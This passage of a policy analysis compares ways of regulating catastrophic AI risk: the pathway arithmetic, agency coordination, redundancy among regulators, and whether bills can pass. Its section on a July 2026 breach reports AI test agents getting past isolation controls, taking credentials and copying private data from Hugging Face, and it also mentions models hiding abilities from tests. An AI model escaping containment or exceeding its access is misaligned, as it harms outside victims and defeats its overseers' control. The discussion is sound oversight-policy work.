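One pathway may also make another more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a company that is racing its competitors and saves money on information security. One of its models leaks, and somebody with bad intentions obtains it. In another scenario, a research team under the same pressure mistakes general improvements in capability for improvements in safety. Models then become more capable sooner, the team has less time to learn how to control them, and eventually it loses control of one. A military race could make such a loss deadlier, because the system might have weapons.

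Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that people who want to prevent the worst outcomes should work on broad measures as well as targeted ones such as technical research on control. They also want policymakers to take ongoing harms seriously because these can grow into larger ones. Their proposed international off-switch for AI systems would require cloud companies to know who their customers are, which would also help against deliberate misuse.

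The scenarios are plausible, but they are illustrations, with no estimates of how likely they are. They are also a weaker argument for a broad programme than they seem. A single security standard for model weights would break the first chain, whether a general AI agency or a cybersecurity agency enforced it. So a connection between two risks may be a reason to spend more on one narrow measure where they connect.

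Hendrycks and colleagues also treat control as a partly separate problem. They think both social and technical measures can address malicious use, competition and poor safety culture, but that control needs a greater share of technical work. An agency that was good at inspecting companies and tracing customers wouldn't necessarily be good at that technical work.

### A worked example

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose there are three known pathways, each carrying 1 unit of risk, and enough money for three measures. A specific measure cuts the risk on its own pathway by 60%, while a shared upstream measure cuts the risk on every pathway by 30%.

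If the government buys three specific measures, each pathway keeps 0.4 units, for a total of 1.2. If it buys one shared measure and two specific ones, two pathways fall to 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 units each, and the third, which has only the shared measure, keeps 0.7. That total is 1.26, so the three specific measures are slightly better.

Suppose there is also a fourth pathway that nobody has identified, again with 1 unit of risk. None of the specific measures reduces that risk, but the shared one reduces it to 0.7. The total risk becomes 2.2 with the three specific measures and 1.96 with the mixture, so the mixture is now better. If the unidentified pathway carries *u* units, the totals are 1.2 + *u* and 1.26 + 0.7*u*, and the mixture is better when *u* is above 0.2.

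This depends on several assumptions, and changing some of them makes a large difference. It assumes that all the measures cost the same, and that the known pathways are equally dangerous and don't affect one another. It also assumes that every known pathway has a specific measure that works, and that the shared measure works as well on an unknown pathway as on a known one. Where a pathway has two measures, the assumption is that each removes its usual percentage of the risk the other leaves.

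| Assumption | Three specific measures: known risk left | One shared and two specific: known risk left | Unnamed risk above which the mixture wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.2 | 1.26 | 0.2 |
| The shared measure cuts risk by only 20% | 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| The shared measure adds nothing where a specific one exists | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| No specific measure works against loss of control | 1.8 | 1.26 | None needed |

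The second row weakens the case for shared measures. If the 30% turns out to be 20%, the shared measure is justified only when the unnamed pathway is more dangerous than any of the known ones. The third row describes a case in which, for example, a developer's tests and a DNA supplier's checks catch the same careless attackers and miss the same skilled ones.

The last row is probably closest to the position today. DNA screening and product security give two of the pathways a downstream measure of their own, but loss of control has no equivalent. Even if there is no unnamed pathway, a specific measure for loss of control would have to remove more than 54% of the risk to do better than the mixture. (The 54% comes from setting 1.8 minus the measure's effect equal to 1.26.) A reliable off switch might remove that much for a system on its developer's own servers, but it would do much less for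 one that had already copied itself elsewhere.

The assumption about unknown pathways is the hardest to defend, because some new dangers may come from small specialist models that no audit of frontier developers would cover. If only half of the risk from unknown pathways involves the companies that the shared measure covers, the break-even point doubles to 0.4.

These sums compare bundles of measures, not the laws that would enact them. A legislature could adopt the mixture's three measures through one comprehensive programme or three separate acts, even though the mixture resembles the layered design.

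### The Hugging Face breach as a test of coverage

In July 2026 OpenAI was internally testing the hacking abilities of several models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on those models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other outside parties. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its models' part on 21 July. The incident was both a cyberattack, since the agents took credentials and some private data, and a failure of control, since no human had told them to attack anyone outside the test.

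The Hugging Face breach fits Chin's labels badly. Chin classes cyberattack as intentional and the work of a single agent, but no person intended this attack and many agents took part. Cyberattack is most like weapons in Chin's table, whereas this breach had more in common with loss of control.

OpenAI's account offers some evidence that one safeguard can protect against both. OpenAI ran these tests without the protections it uses for its public products. In later tests of the same kind, the set-up from its public product could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

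The company produced these figures itself, after it knew what to look for. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the research firms METR and Redwood Research analysed the incident at OpenAI's request, but their analysis covered only 7 to 13 July. The figures also don't apply to biology, because the monitoring looks for an agent that does something its developer doesn't want. A model that helps a poisoner may be doing exactly what its user asked, and catching that means recognising a dangerous request.

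Reporting rules for victims of cyberattacks would have applied to the breach, but they would have revealed little. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A cybersecurity agency that relied on victims' reports would have known that an AI agent had attacked a company, but not that the agent came from another company's test.

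The AI Kill Switch Act, which was written for loss of control, might not have applied, because it excludes red-teaming and other structured testing. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. The bill defines it as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents got out. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on their test tasks, and that "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, doesn't require a controlled environment. Both readings seem reasonable, and that ambiguity is a flaw in an emergency power.

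The bill covers only systems offered to others, which raises a similar doubt, because the model behind most of the attack was for internal use only. OpenAI says that agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also copied some private evaluation data hosted on Hugging Face into a public dataset there. The company might have had duties because of that model if it was already selling access to it and had earned enough from it the year before, but it would be odd for the law to apply only because of a model that played a minor part.

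The timing explains some of this. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just before Hugging Face breach, AI kill switch bill was introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Yet when the sponsors announced the bill on 23 July, they cited the breach as an example of the risks it would address. An amendment could fix the problem without widening the bill's subject. It could end the exclusion for testing as soon as a system affects anything outside the test, and extend the duties to models that a company keeps to itself.

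The state laws on frontier developers aren't clearly better. The Institute for Law & AI found it "seems far from clear" whether the breach triggered mandatory reports under the California, New York and Illinois laws. Another duty, under California's *SB 53*, could have helped earlier. It requires large developers to summarise for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This covers models that haven't been released to customers, but only if the company has assessed them and if a test counts as internal use. Among the layered proposals, the FRONTIER Act is still the most likely to cover the breach.

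A comprehensive law like the one Sanders and Casar propose, with a regulator watching frontier systems at every stage, would have covered the tests without any argument over definitions, but the regulator might not have noticed anything. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself missed several signs, or failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent with forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a security incident in early July didn't grasp the wider problem.

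The May sighting is the kind of near miss that respondents to the mitigation survey wanted companies to report. If a law had required a report within 15 days, a regulator would have had it by about mid-June, roughly a month before the break-in. But a deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of an incident may never start if the staff who see it don't recognise it as an incident. A duty to report something easy to observe, such as any unauthorised internet access by a model under test, would be easier to follow and enforce.

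The breach is therefore a good reason to handle cyberattack and loss of control together, at least inside the developer. It is a much weaker reason to choose any one of the three designs, because coverage depended mostly on whether a law applied to internal testing and unreleased models, and a law of any breadth can include or omit these.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Evaluators could directly measure how far the same safeguards work against different risks. They could test several models before and after adding one safeguard, scoring useful help with dangerous biology, success at hacking, and attempts to escape containment. If all three scores fell by similar amounts, the case for joint upstream policy would be strong. If hacking and escape fell but biology didn't, which seems more likely when the safeguard is monitoring, a legislature would have a reason to handle hacking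 and escape together and biology separately.

A similar trial could test audits. A general team and a group of specialists would examine the same model without seeing each other's work, then compare the serious problems each found. If the specialists found many that the general team had missed, a single inspection would save money but miss too much. Downstream measures also need figures. Mock orders to DNA suppliers, which the new American policy already provides for, could show how many dangerous orders get through with and without screening.

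The size of the unnamed risk is the hardest thing to estimate. A shared register of serious incidents and near misses would help if independent investigators recorded the cause of each and whether it belonged to a named pathway. In the first version of the worked example, the mixture does better when unnamed risk is more than a sixteenth of the total (0.2 units out of 3.2). If a tenth of serious incidents fell outside the list year after year, that would be evidence for shared measures. A share close to zero would be weaker evidence for specific ones, because small incidents may be a poor guide to the causes of a catastrophe.

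## What coordination costs and what overlap buys

Even if one team tests models for both hacking and escape, somebody still has to connect that team with the officials who oversee DNA suppliers and power grids. This takes effort whether they all work for one agency or for several. Biber (2012), a law professor at Berkeley, calls decision-making by multiple agencies a fundamental problem, because the question of how far to lump decisions together or split them will always arise. The problem is also common, since the average American law delegates power to almost three executive agencies, according to *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*.

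### Fragmentation, overlap and duplication

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, uses three terms for divided responsibilities. Fragmentation means that more than one agency works in the same broad area. Overlap means that agencies have similar goals or activities, or serve similar people. Duplication means that they do the same thing for the same people.

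If a health department oversees DNA orders and a cybersecurity agency oversees power grids, responsibility is fragmented but overlaps little. If both also test new AI models before release, their work overlaps. They duplicate each other only if they run the same tests on the same models, and even then the second agency may catch a mistake the first made.

Jacob Gersen, a law professor at Harvard, wrote in 2006 about both overlapping jurisdiction and "underlapping" jurisdiction, a gap that no agency's mandate covers. The two can easily exist together. Several British regulators may have a say in how a hospital uses a model, for example, while none of them can stop the developer from releasing it.

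Coordination is a separate matter from overlap, because agencies may work closely together or never speak, whether or not they do the same job. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, warn against treating the two as one question. In *NEPA, the ESA, and the Tradeoffs of Interagency Coordination*, they recommend judging each function of government separately. For AI, a government might put all model testing in one laboratory and leave inspections to the bodies that already do them.

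Freeman and Rossi's *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) gives the fullest account of how agencies share work. They avoid the word "redundancy" because it suggests literal duplication, which they consider only one part of how agencies' work overlaps. The table lists the four arrangements they describe and adds hypothetical AI examples.

| Arrangement | American example | Possible AI version |
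|---|---|---|
| Two agencies have essentially the same function | The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce antitrust law | Two bodies test models for help with pathogens |
| Agencies do similar work in different areas | The Food and Drug Administration covers most foods, but the Agriculture Department covers meat and poultry | Health and energy regulators each supervise AI in their own sector |
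| Agencies with different missions must cooperate on a task | Managers of federal land work with law enforcement on border security | A regulator of AI developers warns the officials who set DNA screening rules about a new toxin |
| Several agencies must agree | A power line across federal land may need approval from several agencies | Health and cybersecurity agencies must both approve a model's release |

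Freeman and Rossi list five possible costs of these arrangements. Agencies may spend time on disputes and lose economies of scale, companies may face inconsistent rules, policies may work against one another, outsiders may find the system harder to monitor, and agencies may drift from what the legislature wanted or do nothing at all. The possible benefits are competition between agencies, better expertise, protection against one agency's failure, room for compromise, and easier monitoring. Monitoring appears on both lists because two agencies are harder to watch than one, but each has a reason to report the other's mistakes. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

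### Ways to join agencies up

The mildest tool is consultation. American pesticide law says that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" other agencies before registering a product, which adds little because it could do so anyway. Under the much stronger Endangered Species Act, an agency that plans a major action must consult the federal wildlife agencies about the risk to protected species. The agency is formally free to reject their advice, but doing so exposes it to penalties and to defeat in court, so in practice the advice can work as a veto.

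Agencies can also sign agreements with one another or write a rule together. The EPA regulates vehicle emissions and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates fuel economy. The same change to an engine affects both, and the two agencies have issued a joint rule. A president can also coordinate agencies through White House offices and councils. Much coordination is less formal. Freeman and Rossi describe a group of career officials who had met over lunch for 25 years to share information about common problems.

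In an emergency, it matters a great deal whether an official must only consult others or also get their consent. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary would have to consult two other senior officials before ordering a shutdown but wouldn't need their consent. *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (Gersen 2014) uses the label "Mother-May-I" for a kind of shared enforcement that requires permission. If the secretary needed permission from the other two officials, one slow reply could leave an escaped system running for hours.

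Duties to coordinate can also make it harder to know whom to blame. *Congress's Agency Coordination* (Shah, 2019) argues that when Congress requires agencies to coordinate, it may blur executive accountability and make the agencies more independent of the president. After an AI disaster, two agencies that had approved a model together could each say that they had relied on the other.

Freeman and Rossi generally prefer better coordination to merging agencies. They argue that mergers are rarely politically possible and may only move a dispute inside the merged agency, as they think happened at the Department of Homeland Security. Freeman worked on several of the policies they discuss as a White House adviser in 2009 and 2010, so she knows them well but isn't a detached observer. They support coordination mostly with argument and example, and don't measure what either option costs.

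### Counting the links

One simple way to estimate the burden of coordination is to count the relationships that regulators have to maintain. If *n* regulators all deal with each other directly, they have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 relationships, so eight regulators have 28. If all eight deal only with one coordinator instead, they have 8.

| Regulators | Pairs if all deal directly | Links through one coordinator |
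|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 28 | 8 |
| 13 | 78 | 13 |
| 27 | 351 | 27 |

Two regulators that deal with each other directly have one link to maintain, and a coordinator adds work by making it two. With three regulators, there are three links either way. Beyond that, the number of links a coordinator saves grows quickly. The 13 British regulators whose remits touch AI would have 78 links if each pair dealt directly, compared with 13 through a coordinator.

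American food safety gives some idea of how this works in practice. According to a newspaper report that Freeman and Rossi quote, it involved more than 15 federal agencies, with 71 agreements between them. Fifteen agencies make 105 pairs, though the comparison is rough because one agreement can cover several agencies and a pair can sign more than one. Still, 71 agreements are a lot to keep up to date, and the GAO concluded in 2008 that the system had inconsistent oversight and ineffective coordination.

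Counting links overstates the benefit of a coordinator. Many pairs of agencies never need to talk, so the real number of direct links is smaller than the formula gives. A coordinator also reduces the number of relationships without reducing the number of messages. If each of the 28 pairs has one matter to settle every week, the coordinator must deal with all 28. If it is overworked or badly run, all eight regulators are affected, whereas with direct links a quarrel between two regulators leaves the other 27 relationships intact.

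Merging the eight regulators into one agency with eight divisions doesn't remove the links either, because the same 28 pairs of specialists may still disagree about priorities. A shared boss can settle their disputes, which is an advantage, and the divisions may also share computer systems and security clearances. But the public may never hear about a dispute inside an agency, whereas separate agencies are more likely to argue where legislators can see them.

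### When is a second check worth having?

The political scientist Landau made the classic argument for overlap in a 1969 article in *Public Administration Review*. He described a flight on which something went wrong with the rudder, and the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau argued that a commercial airliner is reliable because it is very redundant, and he defended redundancy in government on similar grounds.

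Suppose a regulator tests AI models before release and misses 20% of the dangerous ones. If a second regulator also misses 20%, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, both will miss a dangerous model only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. The second check therefore catches four-fifths of the dangerous models that the first one misses.

In practice, checks are rarely independent. Two regulators might use the same benchmark, hire the same contractor or rely on the same data from the developer. A model that can recognise a test and hide its abilities might fool both. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail for the same reason.

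Suppose 30% of each regulator's misses have a shared cause. Then both regulators miss the same 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of dangerous models. Each misses another 14% for reasons of its own, and these misses overlap for 0.14² = 1.96% of models. Together the regulators miss about 8%, twice as many as if their misses were independent but far fewer than the 20% one regulator would miss alone.

| Checks on a model | Share of misses with a common cause | Dangerous models missed |
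|---|---|---|
| One | – | 20% |
| Two | None | 4% |
| Two | 10% | 5.2% |
| Two | 30% | 8.0% |
| Three | 30% | 6.3% |
| Two | All | 20% |

The table suggests that a government with two regulators should pay to make them more different before it pays for a third. Cutting the shared causes from 30% to 10% reduces misses to 5.2%. Adding a third regulator with the same blind spots reduces them only to 6.3%, and adding more could not reduce them below 6%.

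More checks can also do harm. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that adding guards at American nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists Sagan's three mechanisms: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. Common-mode error occurs when an added safeguard introduces a fault that affects the whole system, such as a guard who is working for thieves. Social shirking occurs when each guard relies on the others, and overcompensation when people take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan tested these mechanisms in a simplified computer simulation of a security system with a growing number of guards. The results supported two of the three, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how often it occurs in a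 government.

All three problems could affect AI regulators. If two agencies each keep a copy of an unreleased model for testing, thieves have one more place to steal it from. A company with two certificates may release a model it would otherwise have held back. Shirking may be the most common of the three. Freeman and Rossi cite the legal scholar Jason Marisam, who argues that giving two agencies the same job most often leads an agency to abdicate it.

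Shirking would cancel the benefit of a second regulator only if it made each regulator roughly twice as careless, which is possible but would take a serious decline. If their mistakes were independent, each would have to miss about 45% of dangerous models before the two together did as badly as one careful regulator. If 30% of the misses had a shared cause, each would have to miss about 40%.

Everything so far assumes that either regulator can stop a model alone. The results are very different if both must agree. Suppose each also wrongly stops 10% of harmless models, and all their mistakes are independent.

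| Who can stop a model | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 20% | 10% |
| Either of two regulators | 4% | 19% |
| Two regulators, only if both agree | 36% | 1% |

A law that lets either of two regulators act alone is safer than relying on a single regulator, but it nearly doubles the number of mistaken stops. A law that requires them to act together protects companies from mistaken stops, but it catches less danger than a single regulator would. Most people worried about catastrophe would presumably accept the extra mistaken stops if each were only a short pause before release. A permanent ban is different because a mistake does much more harm.

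### A regulator that stops trying

Regulators can also fail because they come to serve the companies they are supposed to supervise (regulatory capture), or because the politicians they answer to don't want them to act. Freeman and Rossi point out that dividing authority raises the cost of lobbying, because lobbyists have to work on several agencies. Dividing authority can also protect against political pressure, as in antitrust, where the Justice Department is part of the executive branch but the Federal Trade Commission was designed to be independent.

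Suppose a regulator misses 20% of dangerous models when it is trying, but there is a 10% chance that it has stopped trying and catches none. A lone regulator then misses 28% on average (0.9 × 20% + 10%). Two regulators that fail independently together miss about 8%. But if one political decision would disable both, they miss about 14%.

Two departments whose heads serve the same president therefore provide less protection than they appear to. A federal agency and a state attorney general answer to different people, and so do an American and a European regulator. This gives advocates of a comprehensive programme a reason to keep some outside check, such as a court, an inspector or another government with the power to act. It is also an objection to giving Commerce exclusive emergency power, as the FRONTIER Act does.

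### Divided enforcement in Europe

The EU AI Act is one statute with many enforcers. The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models. National authorities, many of which will be existing sector regulators, supervise most systems that companies build on those models.

Suppose a hospital's diagnostic system, which one company built on another's general-purpose model, gives dangerous advice. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a national authority investigates the system. If it can't finish because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant. That delay is tolerable for most faulty products but would be far too slow for an agent that was spreading between hospitals. The AI Office would then have to use its own powers over the model.

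A European AI Board with a representative from each of the 27 member states helps the authorities coordinate across borders, so they don't need a separate relationship for each of the 351 pairs of countries. Within each country, the Act requires the government to facilitate coordination between its own authorities but doesn't specify an institution or procedure for it. Some countries may therefore end up with a strong national coordinator and others with little more than a contact list.

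The EU has missed several of its own deadlines. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, and a number, including Germany, were late. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models was due on 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July, about ten weeks late. The number of bodies involved may not be to blame, since a centralised process might have been slow as well. The American policy on DNA screening came from a single national government and was fifteen months late.

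### Cooperation between British regulators

Britain has relied on a forum instead of a statute. The competition, communications and data protection regulators set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the financial conduct regulator joined in 2021. With four members, there are only six pairs of regulators to coordinate, which helps explain why the arrangement is manageable. The forum publishes joint plans and has run an advice service for companies whose questions concern more than one regulator.

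The government announced £2 million for that service in 2023. In 2024 it promised a further £10 million to build regulators' AI skills, or about £770,000 each if split equally among all 13. These project budgets exclude the hours that senior staff spend on meetings and joint drafting, and the decisions delayed while regulators consult one another, so the real cost could be only a little higher or several times higher.

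For catastrophic risk, the forum's limits matter more than its cost. None of its four members specialises in pathogens, power grids or loss of control. Cooperation also doesn't give regulators new legal powers, so working together more closely wouldn't allow them to block a dangerous model. The forum may well save companies some trouble over privacy and competition, but it's poor evidence that voluntary cooperation would work in an emergency.

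### Plans that nobody has compared

The developers have a coordination problem too. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies' safety policies focus on preventing a disaster and contain little about what different organisations would do if prevention failed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, but these thresholds are internal and organised by type of hazard. They don't cover a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety procedures, or a model that copies itself out of a company and then does nothing obviously harmful.

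Mengesha thinks this is a predictable result of incentives. A company that slows down or keeps staff on standby pays the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. In climate cooperation experiments that Mengesha cites, people stopped contributing enough to avoid a disaster when they didn't know what the threshold for it was.

The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority:

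1. An independent panel writes a set of scenarios, such as the theft of a model or an attack on infrastructure.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan in advance. It states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. The registry compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts. It might find, for instance, that a power company expects a developer to keep a model running while the developer plans to switch it off.
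4. Participants rehearse, and the panel revises the scenarios after exercises and real incidents.

Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with easier access to public computing power or government contracts, and requiring companies to post bonds they would lose if they failed to act as promised. The simplest version needs only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises.

This idea is attractive because it could work under any of the three designs. It also keeps the number of links low, since each organisation files once instead of negotiating with all the others. But a filed plan may describe abilities that a company doesn't have. Mengesha accepts that risk, as well as the risks that plans create false confidence and that interested parties influence the choice of scenarios. The Hugging Face breach suggests another limit. OpenAI acknowledged its models' part five days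 after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. A shared plan might have shortened that delay, but a company can't follow its plan for an escaped agent until it knows that one has escaped.

Mengesha calls this exchange of plans the cheapest form of coordination available. That may be right, but there is no estimate of staff time, no price for the bonds and no trial.

### A coordinator modelled on financial supervision

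*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a more ambitious hub, for models that developers use internally. In finance, "macro-prudential" supervisors look for risks that build up across the whole system rather than weaknesses in a single bank. Mehta thinks AI policy has tools for individual models but few for problems that several laboratories share, such as a method of bypassing safeguards that works on all their systems.

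Under the proposal, company testers and independent researchers would send reports to a government coordinator, which would judge how serious each one was and pass it to one of four working groups. These would cover cyberattack, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models, and would have prepared responses, such as isolating a network. Because the coordinator would see reports from every laboratory, it could notice that the same attack had succeeded at two of them within a short period. In Mehta's American example, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receives the reports and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates them, though neither now has a mandate to require reports or enforce such a system.

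A second part is based on the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. Riskier models would need more testing, tighter isolation or slower deployment. One measure of risk multiplies the computing power used to train a model by its autonomy and its reach, both scored from 0 to 1. A model with 100 units of computing power, autonomy of 0.9 and reach of 0.01 scores 0.9. A weaker commercial model with 20 units, and 0.5 for both autonomy and reach, scores 5.

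The powerful model scores low only while it stays isolated. If it got out and its reach rose to 0.5, its score would jump from 0.9 to 45. OpenAI's agents did roughly this in July. Mehta anticipates the problem and includes a minimum reach value for highly capable models, so the protection depends on how high officials set that minimum.

Another measure counts hours of adversarial testing but gives less weight to testers who lack independence or access. If testers who can only send a model questions get an illustrative weight of 0.2, 1,000 hours of their independent testing count as 200. Mehta also wants to discount hours spent repeating what other testers have covered. This is sensible, since checks that miss the same problems add little.

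Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking fails in some respects. Supervisors can audit a bank's balance sheet, markets constantly reprice its risks, and a central bank can lend in a crisis. AI has no equivalent of these, and its capabilities change in weeks or months, while a credit cycle lasts several years. AI companies might also improve their scores without becoming safer, as banks have done with their own risk models.

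The coordinator could also be dangerous. A government might use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, demand backdoors or punish a laboratory that is out of favour. Mehta proposes legal limits on the use of data, judicial review and an expiry date after which the system lapses unless legislators renew it. The same worry applies to any powerful AI agency, and supporters of a single regulator should take it at least as seriously as ordinary regulatory capture.

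### What nobody has measured

Very little of this debate rests on measured costs. Researchers have counted agencies, agreements, missed deadlines and some budgets. Claims that a single agency would save money, that overlap slows companies down, or that a coordinator would speed up the response to a dangerous model are mostly assertions, as are many of the replies to them.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how prepared 24 countries were, using public information up to the end of August. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30%, so at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. This suggests that creating a body is easier than getting information to move through it. But the assessment didn't compare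 countries with one regulator to those with many, and public documents may not show how well officials work together.

Governments could collect better figures fairly cheaply by recording the staff hours agencies spend on joint work, how often two regulators give a company conflicting instructions, and how long a warning takes to reach someone who can act on it. Mehta's proposed exercises would measure how long it takes to assess a report and how many organisations adopt the recommended protection. Officials could run the same exercise with separate agencies, with a coordinator and with a single chain of command.

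Researchers could also measure the value of overlap by building dangerous abilities into 100 test models and asking two agencies to examine them without sharing results. Suppose each agency misses 20. If both miss the same 4, their errors look independent and the second agency is well worth having. If both miss the same 8, about 30% of their misses probably share a cause. If both miss the same 20, the government is paying for a second agency that catches nothing the first missed.

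## Which design can be enacted and kept in force

None of the three designs protects anyone until a legislature enacts it, and later legislatures can undo it. There is reasonably good evidence, at least for the United States, that no legislature will pass a comprehensive law. Many people conclude that governments should settle for something smaller, but they assume that a comprehensive law would be best, and the evidence for that is weaker than they think.

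### What 24 experts expected in early 2025

The closest thing to a systematic test is a RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer questions over several rounds and can revise their views. In three rounds during January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might lead developers to make a catastrophe less likely.

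The panel thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising categories. It ranked mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors least promising. The experts saw little chance that the federal government would adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, and by the last round they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. Romanosky and colleagues conclude that progress may depend on the states and on voluntary action. They suggest modest improvements, such as legal safe harbours that would let researchers look for flaws in AI systems without fear of being sued.

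The panel was also unsure whether most of the measures were desirable, so the study doesn't show that experts want a comprehensive law but doubt it can be passed. The panel's verdict on audits seems to conflict with the strong support for them in the survey by Uuk and colleagues, but that survey assumed that the law required audits, whereas RAND's panel had to consider whether it ever would. The two groups could both be right if audits work well once required but a requirement is very hard to bring into force.

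The answers are also dated, because they predate the Hugging Face breach, the export-control order against Anthropic and the midterm elections. The study didn't compare a comprehensive programme with separate instruments or a layered design, and it's unclear which of today's bills the panel would have called comprehensive. The FRONTIER Act, for example, covers few companies but relies on the mandatory audits that the panel ranked near the bottom. The panel's hopes for the states have held up better, as California, New York and Illinois have all since passed laws on frontier developers.

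### One bill or three?

Suppose a single bill covering three pathways has a 10% chance of passing, while three separate bills, one for each pathway, each have a 25% chance. The separate bills would cover more pathways on average, 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 compared with 3 × 0.10 = 0.3 for the single bill. But the single bill is more likely to cover all three pathways. It has a 10% chance of doing so, compared with 0.25³, or about 1.6%, for the separate bills if they pass or fail independently.

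The choice therefore depends on what partial cover is worth. If full cover is worth 1, covering one pathway is worth *a* and covering two is worth 2*a*, the separate bills do better whenever *a* is above 0.12. If each pathway contributed equally, *a* would be a third, so partial cover would have to lose almost two-thirds of its value before the single bill did better.

Partial cover could lose that much if attackers switched methods. A terrorist who can't get help with a virus might ask about nerve gas instead, and a law that covered only biology would then achieve little. This worry applies to deliberate attacks by people who don't mind which weapon they use, but not to a model that escapes control, since the escape isn't a substitute for some other plan.

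The independence of the bills matters as well, as the table shows.

| | Pathways covered on average | Chance that all three are covered | Chance that none is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bill for all three, 10% chance | 0.3 | 10% | 90% |
| Three bills at 25%, independent | 0.75 | 1.6% | 42% |
| Three bills at 25%, which pass or fail together | 0.75 | 25% | 75% |
| Three bills at 25%, with time for only one | 0.75 | 0% | 25% |
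| One narrow law on developers that names all three, 20% chance | 0.6 | 20% | 80% |

A legislature might pass all three bills together after a shocking incident, or have time for only one if its calendar is crowded. The narrow law in the last row provides slightly less cover on average but is much more likely to reach every pathway, although only upstream.

All these percentages are invented, and the comparison is very sensitive to the single bill's 10% chance of passing. If that chance were 25%, the single bill would match the separate bills on average cover and easily beat the independent ones on full cover. That could happen if its sponsors won votes by putting something in it for everyone. Real rates of passage offer only a rough check. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, or about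 one in eight. Those bills dealt with subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI systems, so the rate for bills on catastrophic risk could be quite different.

### What happened to ambitious laws

California comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the same governor vetoed one frontier AI bill and signed another a year later. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, hire independent auditors, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it selected models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous.

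Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out principles that officials could consider when writing new laws, and focused mainly on frontier models. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, followed it with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

SB 53 still selects developers by computing power, which Newsom had complained about, but Wiener had dropped the earlier bill's shutdown requirement, audits and ban on releasing dangerous models. Both bills were narrow in subject, so breadth can't explain why one failed and the other passed. The lighter duties are a more likely explanation, although the experts' report and another year of argument may also have helped.

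Colorado's experience is a better warning about broad laws. Its 2024 AI Act governed automated decisions in many fields, including jobs, housing and health care. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department sued, but the legislature rewrote the act before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement in May 2026. It relies mostly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

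The EU has kept its comprehensive act but postponed much of it. The duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that sorts job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. National Law Review reported that an amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The law moved the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready.

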